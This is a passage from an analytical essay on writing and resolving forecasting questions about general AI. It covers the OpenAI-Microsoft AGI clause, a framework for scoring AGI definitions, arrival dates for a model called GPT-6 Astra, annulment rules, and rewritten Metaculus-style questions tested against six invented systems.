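The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. It could have rejected a false claim, but it had no stated power to recognize AGI that OpenAI had not declared, or AGI built by Google.

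In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead. The statement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so the panel may still exist on paper, but little seems to depend on it. The companies chose a date instead, which neither can dispute, but they didn't publicly give their reasons.

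### Who writes, certifies and revises the definition

Aguilera Briones uses this contract as a case study for a framework that scores definitions of AGI by how well each would let independent judges reach a public verdict. The framework has five criteria: whether the definition can be turned into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies if the system must set its own goals, whether it identifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

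| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A full profile of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
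| Speed of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Economic definitions get mediocre scores on every criterion, which seems about right because they compare AI with human workers but don't specify which occupations count, how good the work has to be or how much supervision is allowed. Some other scores are easier to dispute, such as the "high" for breadth given to Chollet's approach, whose benchmark consists entirely of puzzles and games.

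The table is best read as one person's carefully explained opinion. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would assign the same scores. Aguilera Briones also says that someone who needs a definition for forecasting should expect to weight the criteria differently.

The second half of the framework is more useful to a question writer. It is an unscored list of facts to record about a definition: who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether anyone can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Applying the list to Kalshi's contract on OpenAI reveals a problem, because OpenAI certifies the result, may gain from it, and chooses when to announce it. Its employees could also know the outcome before anyone else. To limit this advantage, Kalshi's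 rules for the contract on any company bar traders who hold material non-public information, but the ban doesn't make the announcement more accurate.

A question writer can't always find a disinterested judge who has access to the system. In that case, the criteria can let the developer supply the evidence and have people with nothing to gain decide whether it is enough.

### Existing, announced, demonstrated and on sale

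All of these methods, and tests too, need a rule for when a system counts as having arrived. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had at least four possible arrival dates.

| Wording in the question | Date for Astra |
|---|---|
| The system exists | Some time before August 1, 2026 |
| The developer has announced it | August 1 |
| Outsiders have seen it demonstrated | By September 3 |
| Customers can buy access | Within days of September 3, as planned |

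OpenAI disclosed on August 1 that it had an internal version of Astra, according to Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026). Polymarket asked when the model would be released to the general public. In one snapshot of the page, traders gave a 13% chance of release by August 31 and a 40% chance by September 15. Traders could be nearly certain that the model existed and still have little idea when the public would get it.

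OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. On September 3 it gave access first to a limited set of organizations, and it reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Most customers therefore bought a somewhat less capable product than the system OpenAI had built, and a question about cyberattacks might have resolved differently for the two.

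The gap for Astra was short, but a company could keep a model for internal use only. The definition of research in the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI already included models intended only for internal deployment.

A delay between building general AI and selling it lowers the probability that it will be on sale by a fixed deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks that in each month of 2030 there is a 1% chance that somebody finishes the first general AI. If developers use such systems only internally for a year before selling them, the chance that one is on sale by the end of 2030 is about 12 percentage points lower than the chance that one exists by then. If developers never sell them, the answer to a question about sales could remain no indefinitely, even while a company was running general AI internally.

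The right wording depends on who is asking. An office worker who wants to know when employers can buy a system to replace office workers should ask about systems on sale. A government that worries about a company using general AI in secret should ask whether one exists, and accept that the resolver may not know. Setting a later deadline for the evidence than for the event can reduce that problem. A question could ask whether a system existed by December 31, 2030, and accept test results, official findings or verified internal documents published up to the end of 2032. Forecasters would wait two more years for their scores, and some systems would remain secret, but the question would be less likely to resolve as no if a system had existed by the 2030 deadline.

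### Annulment and amendment

Sometimes the criteria don't produce a clear answer. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced, but it was unclear whether she was singing along. Kalshi judged her appearance ambiguous and settled at the last price before it had paused trading, which paid $0.26 per yes contract and $0.74 per no contract (Fortune, 2026). Polymarket resolved its contract as yes, which traders disputed. Exchanges that disagree about a performance on live television may well disagree about whether a company has built general AI.

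A question's rule for disputed outcomes affects the forecasts, even if the rule is to annul the question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 20% chance of a dispute that nobody can settle. The best forecast is 30% if disputes resolve as no and 50% if they resolve as yes. If disputes lead to annulment, the forecast counts only in the clear cases, so the best one is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%. A reader who doesn't know the rule could mistake these numbers for three different opinions about AI.

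Question writers should therefore specify in advance how to handle unclear cases. Annulment is the best outcome when two readings were both reasonable from the start and give opposite answers, or when the evidence needed to resolve the question has disappeared and the criteria include no substitute. It is a bad response to an embarrassing result. If an unimpressive system meets every written condition, the forecasters who noticed that this was possible deserve their points, and the platform can also open a better question.

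It is harder to decide how a question should resolve when a developer refuses to provide evidence. If the question is annulled, a company can get rid of a question it dislikes by staying silent. Resolving it as no means forecasters also have to predict whether the company will cooperate, but at least they know this when they start. Resolving as no is usually better for a question about demonstrated ability, because an ability has not been demonstrated if the evidence is withheld.

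Amendments are safest before anyone has forecast. Afterwards, a platform can still fix a broken link or replace a statistical series with its official successor, provided that it dates the change and keeps the old text visible. It shouldn't move a threshold once results are known, even if the threshold turns out to be foolish, and it shouldn't replace a judge. If a question written in late 2025 had asked whether the panel in the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement would verify AGI by 2030, the platform could now leave it open and resolve it as no at the deadline, or annul it if the companies confirmed that the panel no longer existed. It shouldn't appoint its own panel, because forecasters had estimated whether OpenAI would choose to ask the experts and what those experts would decide under a contract worth billions of dollars.

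## One question rewritten and tried on six kinds of system

People have forecast on Metaculus question 3479, the "weakly general AI" question, since 2020, so Metaculus can't fairly reword it, but it could open new questions alongside it. The three below are about a product, a single trained model and the job market. Their dates, thresholds and sample sizes are illustrative, as are the six systems that follow.

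### Other faults in the original

Like the "unified" clause, the Atari item needs repair. It requires a system to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of them, so a program that beats the level may still fail. The question also doesn't specify whether the system must visit all the rooms in one game or can do so over many games.

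The limit of 100 hours of "real-time play" is unclear for a model that thinks between moves. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, who had the model play Portal with the game paused while it thought. The run took 24 hours, but the video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut. At that pace, 100 hours including pauses would contain only about eight hours of play. Astra also received the character's position, but question 3479 allows only visual inputs.

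A question about a game also needs a rule about starting again. In a 141-hour Minecraft test by the firm Vals AI, Astra got further than any earlier AI before an exploding monster destroyed its best equipment and the bed where it would return after dying. It then spent several hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. The question's criteria determine whether a run like that counts as a failure or as the first of several attempts.

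The original question also gives its author a vote in disputes, although Metaculus tells writers not to give question authors any power over resolution. It accepts a developer's statement as evidence too, but Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against relying on anyone to say particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. At Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI's president called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*.

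### The behavioural version

*Before January 1, 2029, will an AI product do 30 kinds of everyday mental task about as well as a typical college graduate?*

| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The system is everything the seller supplies under one product name and plan, including any routers, tools and models. | The tester can buy a product without knowing what is inside. |
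| Tasks | The tester writes 20 new items for each of 30 kinds of task. Four kinds are fixed: text conversation, ambiguous sentences, school mathematics from page images, and learning a new video game. The tester draws the other 26 at random from a secret list of at least 300. | The four fixed kinds resemble the original tasks, and the draw exposes systems built only for those four. |
| Human standard | At least 50 college graduates try each kind with the same instructions and tools. If they average below 90%, the tester draws or writes a replacement. | The original asked for tasks that graduates find easy. |
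| Pass mark | The product gets at least 90% of all 600 items right, and at least 12 of the 20 in every kind. | A high average can't hide a missing ability. |
| Game rules | The product sees only the screen. The game pauses while it thinks. It gets ten hours of play per game and may start again within them. | These rules settle the three doubts about games above. |
| Preparation | The developer may not change the product after the tester starts writing items. The tester runs each kind within one day. The product may write programs or train models during the test. | The developer can't add specialists for the test, but the product can make its own. |
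| Tools | The tester supplies a browser and a place to run code. Both block other AI services and downloads of trained models. | Office workers use tools, but renting a second AI would change the system. |
| Attempts and cost | The product submits one answer per item. The whole test costs at most $60,000 in 2026 dollars, at public prices. | This excludes guessing and absurdly expensive runs. |
| People | Nobody may help the product, except a person who is part of the task. On ten kinds, it gets a quarter of the fastest graduate's time. On the others, the developer must state publicly that nobody helped. | Hidden workers would miss the short limits. |
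| Resolver | Three people named in the question decide by majority, with two named reserves. None of them wrote the question or has a financial interest in an AI developer. | Forecasters know who will decide, and the author has no vote. |
| Evidence | A named independent tester publishes every item, answer and bill by March 31, 2029. It tests up to five products a year, once each, and the resolvers choose them. | Somebody has agreed to run the test, and developers can't keep trying until they are lucky. |
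| Fallback | A product fails if its developer refuses access or a required statement, or if the resolvers find by March 31, 2029 that the statement was false. If the tester closes, the resolvers appoint another. If nobody completes a test in 2028, the platform annuls the question. | A company can't cancel the question by staying silent. |

The pass mark allows for some bad luck. A product that gets each item right 92% of the time would reach 90% overall in about 97% of tests.

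The graduates and test writers needed for this version would probably cost much more than the $60,000 limit on the product, so a platform shouldn't open the question until somebody has promised the money. On Metaculus, a Resolution Council, which is a person or group named in the criteria, could resolve the question and would only have to read the tester's report. Metaculus reserves these councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site.

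A published benchmark would be cheaper but would soon be out of date. Goldstuck reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work on a computer, more than double the 18.1% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The one-model version

*Before January 1, 2029, will a single trained AI model do 30 kinds of everyday mental task about as well as a typical college graduate?*

This version replaces the system boundary with the clauses below and keeps the rest of the behavioural version word for word. A platform should still print the whole text on both pages, because Metaculus discourages criteria that depend on another question. Metaculus reasons that copying out the terms encourages forecasters to reread them, and that they may then notice ambiguities.

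| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The system is one product in which one set of trained weights produces every answer. All parts of the network trained together for at least part of their training. | This excludes routers over several models, and separate networks saved as one file. |
| Copies and tools | The product may run many copies of the model, use ordinary programs, and use any model it trains during the test. | A thousand copies share one set of weights, and tools made during the test are the model's own work. |
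| Filters | A separate model may block an answer, but not write or change one. | A safety filter shouldn't disqualify an otherwise single model. |
| Proof | The developer publishes the weights, or signs a public statement that the product met these conditions throughout the test. | Outsiders usually can't see inside a closed product. |
| No proof | If the developer provides neither, the product fails. | Forecasters know in advance what silence means. |

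Both questions use the same tasks, conditions, resolver, evidence and fallback, so one round of testing can resolve both. The one-model version relies more on the developer's honesty, and a lie about the number of models may be harder to catch than a hidden worker.

### The economic version

*Will employment in most kinds of US office work be at least 30% lower in 2032 than in 2024, while the economy has grown?*

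| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Any number of AI systems may contribute, connected or not. | Employment figures don't show which system did the work. |
| Tasks | The question covers six groups of occupations in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey: business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; law; arts and media; and office support. | One specialist, such as a call center program, is unlikely to shrink most of them. |
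| Threshold | In at least four groups, average employment in 2032 is at least 30% below its 2024 average. | Small declines happen for many reasons. |
| Condition | US economic output, adjusted for inflation, is at least 10% higher in 2032 than in 2024. | This rules out an ordinary depression. |
| Resolver | The platform's administrators look up the figures. | No judgment about AI is necessary. |
| Evidence | They use the first annual averages for 2032 and the 2024 figures available at that time, all published by June 30, 2033. | Later revisions can't reopen the question. |
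| Fallback | If a month is missing, they average the others. If the bureau redraws the groups, they use its official conversion. If four comparable groups aren't available, the question resolves as ambiguous. | The source may change over eight years. |

Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Neither resolution affects anyone's score.

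The title doesn't mention AI because nothing in the criteria would establish that AI caused the decline. The question might resolve yes if companies moved office work abroad, for instance. A panel could decide the cause, but that would bring back the arguments about judgment that using statistics avoids. This version's criteria are also much harder to meet than the original's, since an AI could do all four tasks in question 3479 without any accountant losing a job.

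Metaculus already has a question on the US employment-to-population ratio "five years after AGI", with a median forecast of 39.7% from 28 people. The five years can't start until somebody decides when AGI arrived, so disputes about the definition of AGI also affect when the question resolves. The economic version avoids this by specifying calendar years.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, may be quicker than other ways to measure paid work, but its tasks are one-shot exercises, far shorter than a job, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out. A question that relied on OpenAI to publish the score could also go unanswered, since the company left the test out of Astra's launch materials.

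### Six systems and four questions

The six systems are invented. Each can do the four original tasks, and all except the bundle can handle the 30 kinds of task in the new test. None of the models in the router product or the team could pass alone. We assume that the resolver knows how each system works and that the developers' statements are true.

- The multimodal model is a single network that handles text, images and games.
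- The product with a router chooses between a fast general model and a slower one.
- The team of agents consists of three general models from different companies, sold as one service.
- The bundle has a specialist for each original task, plus others for whatever its developer expected the new test to include.
- The general model that trains a specialist answers most requests itself, but trains a small game-playing network when it meets a new game.
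- The service with people inside sends difficult requests to hidden workers.

| System | Original | One-model | Behavioural | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Product with a router | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Team of agents | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Bundle of specialists | No | No | No | No |
| General model that trains a specialist | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
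| Service with people inside | No | No | No | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the router qualifies under the original question. Metaculus excludes only "specialized" sub-systems, but a strict committee could still say that two general models aren't "a single system". The same doubt applies to the team of three agents, and the team's instructions might add another. If one agent always plays the games, it is a general model by training but works as a specialist.

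The general model is a difficult case because its game-playing network is the kind of sub-system the original question was meant to exclude, except that the model made it without help. Astra did something similar with ordinary code in an ARC Prize test that let it run programs. It wrote one program to navigate a maze, another for combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. Few people would call Astra narrow for writing them, but someone could reasonably raise that objection when the tool is a second neural network.

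In the economic column, four systems are unclear even though the criteria are definite, because a system's abilities don't determine how many employers will use it, or how soon. The service with people inside is unclear because the verdict depends partly on where the workers live. If they are in the United States and do the same kind of work, many of the jobs just move to another company, but if they are abroad, US employment could fall by 30% with hardly any AI involved.

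The behavioural version is very likely, but not certain, to resolve "no" for the bundle. If the bundle's specialists cover 90% of the kinds on the secret list, there is about a 6% chance (0.9²⁶) that all 26 random draws fall within that coverage. A "no" on the original version depends on the resolver knowing what is inside the bundle.

### Two forecasts from the same view of AI

The "unclear" verdicts affect forecasts well before anyone has to resolve the question. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that some system will do the original tasks by a deadline, and a 60% chance that the first such system is a composite one. Suppose too that no single-model system will follow in time if a composite system comes first. If *a* is the probability that the resolver accepts a composite system, the forecast should be

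0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6 × *a*)

A forecaster who expects a relaxed resolver, with *a* at 90%, should forecast 75%, while one who expects a strict resolver, with *a* at 20%, should forecast 42%. These inputs are illustrative, but the 33-point difference comes entirely from different guesses about the resolver.

A reader can't tell from the forecast how likely the forecaster thinks the capability is, either. Someone who gives it only a 45% chance, and expects the relaxed resolver, would also say 42%. A company deciding how quickly to prepare for AI would want to distinguish this person from the other forecaster, who thinks the technology will very probably arrive.

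If a composite system arrives and the resolver accepts it, the forecast of 75% gets a Brier score of about 0.06 and the forecast of 42% gets 0.34, where lower is better. If the resolver rejects it, the scores are about 0.57 and 0.17. The system has done the same tasks in both cases, so which forecast scores better depends on the resolver's decision. Metaculus recognizes this unfairness and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. When two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own.

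Resolvers do differ in practice, as Kalshi and Polymarket did over Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance.

The gap between the two forecasts is largest when no single model follows before the deadline, as assumed here. If there were a 50% chance of one following, the forecasts would be about 78% and 61%. The gap would be half as large because even the strict resolver would often have a model to accept. Ambiguity about the boundary therefore matters most when the deadline is close or single models are far behind.

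### Publishing questions in pairs

If a platform publishes the behavioural and one-model versions together, forecasters don't have to guess how the resolver will interpret the question. With the same illustrative beliefs applied to the new test, both forecasters would agree on 80% for the behavioural version and 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% for the one-model version. The 48-point gap is the probability that a composite system passes by the deadline and no single model does.

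The pair works only because the two questions are identical except for the boundary. If one also had a later deadline or a lower pass mark, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the boundary. So the economic version can't be paired with either of the others, although it is still worth asking.

Since a looser boundary can't make yes less likely, a higher forecast for the one-model version would mean that somebody had misread the criteria. The platform should ask the same people to forecast both versions, because two different crowds could give different forecasts for reasons unrelated to the boundary. Metaculus can show related questions on one page as a question group, but it doesn't require people to forecast every question in the group or keep their forecasts consistent.

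A small gap is useful too. If forecasters give 80% to one version and 78% to the other, the boundary hardly matters, and the next question can leave it out. Metaculus similarly advises removing complicating details that don't make the question more insightful.

ARC Prize does something similar with test scores. It publishes results for both the standard harness and the provider adapter, so readers can see how much the harness contributes.

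Asking a question twice used to be a burden because skilled forecasters were scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and means waiting weeks. It reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions and can answer new ones on request. A writer could therefore try several boundaries in an afternoon before choosing which pair to publish.

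The writer should ask the AI two separate questions, whether any system will pass and whether a single model will pass, rather than the conditional question "If a system passes, will it be a single model?" About a year earlier, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and it isn't clear how much they have improved. Dividing the second forecast by the first answers the conditional question. In the example, the forecasts are 80% and 32%, so the chance that a single model passes if anything does is 32% ÷ 80%, or 40%.

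### A checklist for someone else's question

Even ordinary words can make a question hard to resolve. Gil describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. The following checks are worth making before forecasting on a question about general AI.

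- Does the title promise more than the criteria deliver? *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warns that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the headline.
- Do the six systems above get definite verdicts? Ask a second person to fill in the table separately. If you disagree about a row, look for the missing sentence in the criteria.
- Is there a cheap way to get a yes? *Best practices for question writing* calls these "trivial pathways". A memorized answer key, a team of hidden workers and a press release are the obvious ones for general AI.
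- Has anybody agreed to run the test and pay for it? If not, lower your forecast to allow for the chance that nobody tries.
- Can the question resolve no? Metaculus warns about questions whose only realistic outcomes are yes and annulled, because they bias the forecast.
- Who decides, and could that person gain from the answer? If the judges aren't named, you are partly forecasting who they will be.
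- What happens if the developer refuses to cooperate or the data source disappears? If the criteria don't cover this, look up the platform's default rule before you choose a number.
- Would a yes change your plans? If you would do the same thing either way, look for a question about the event that would change them.
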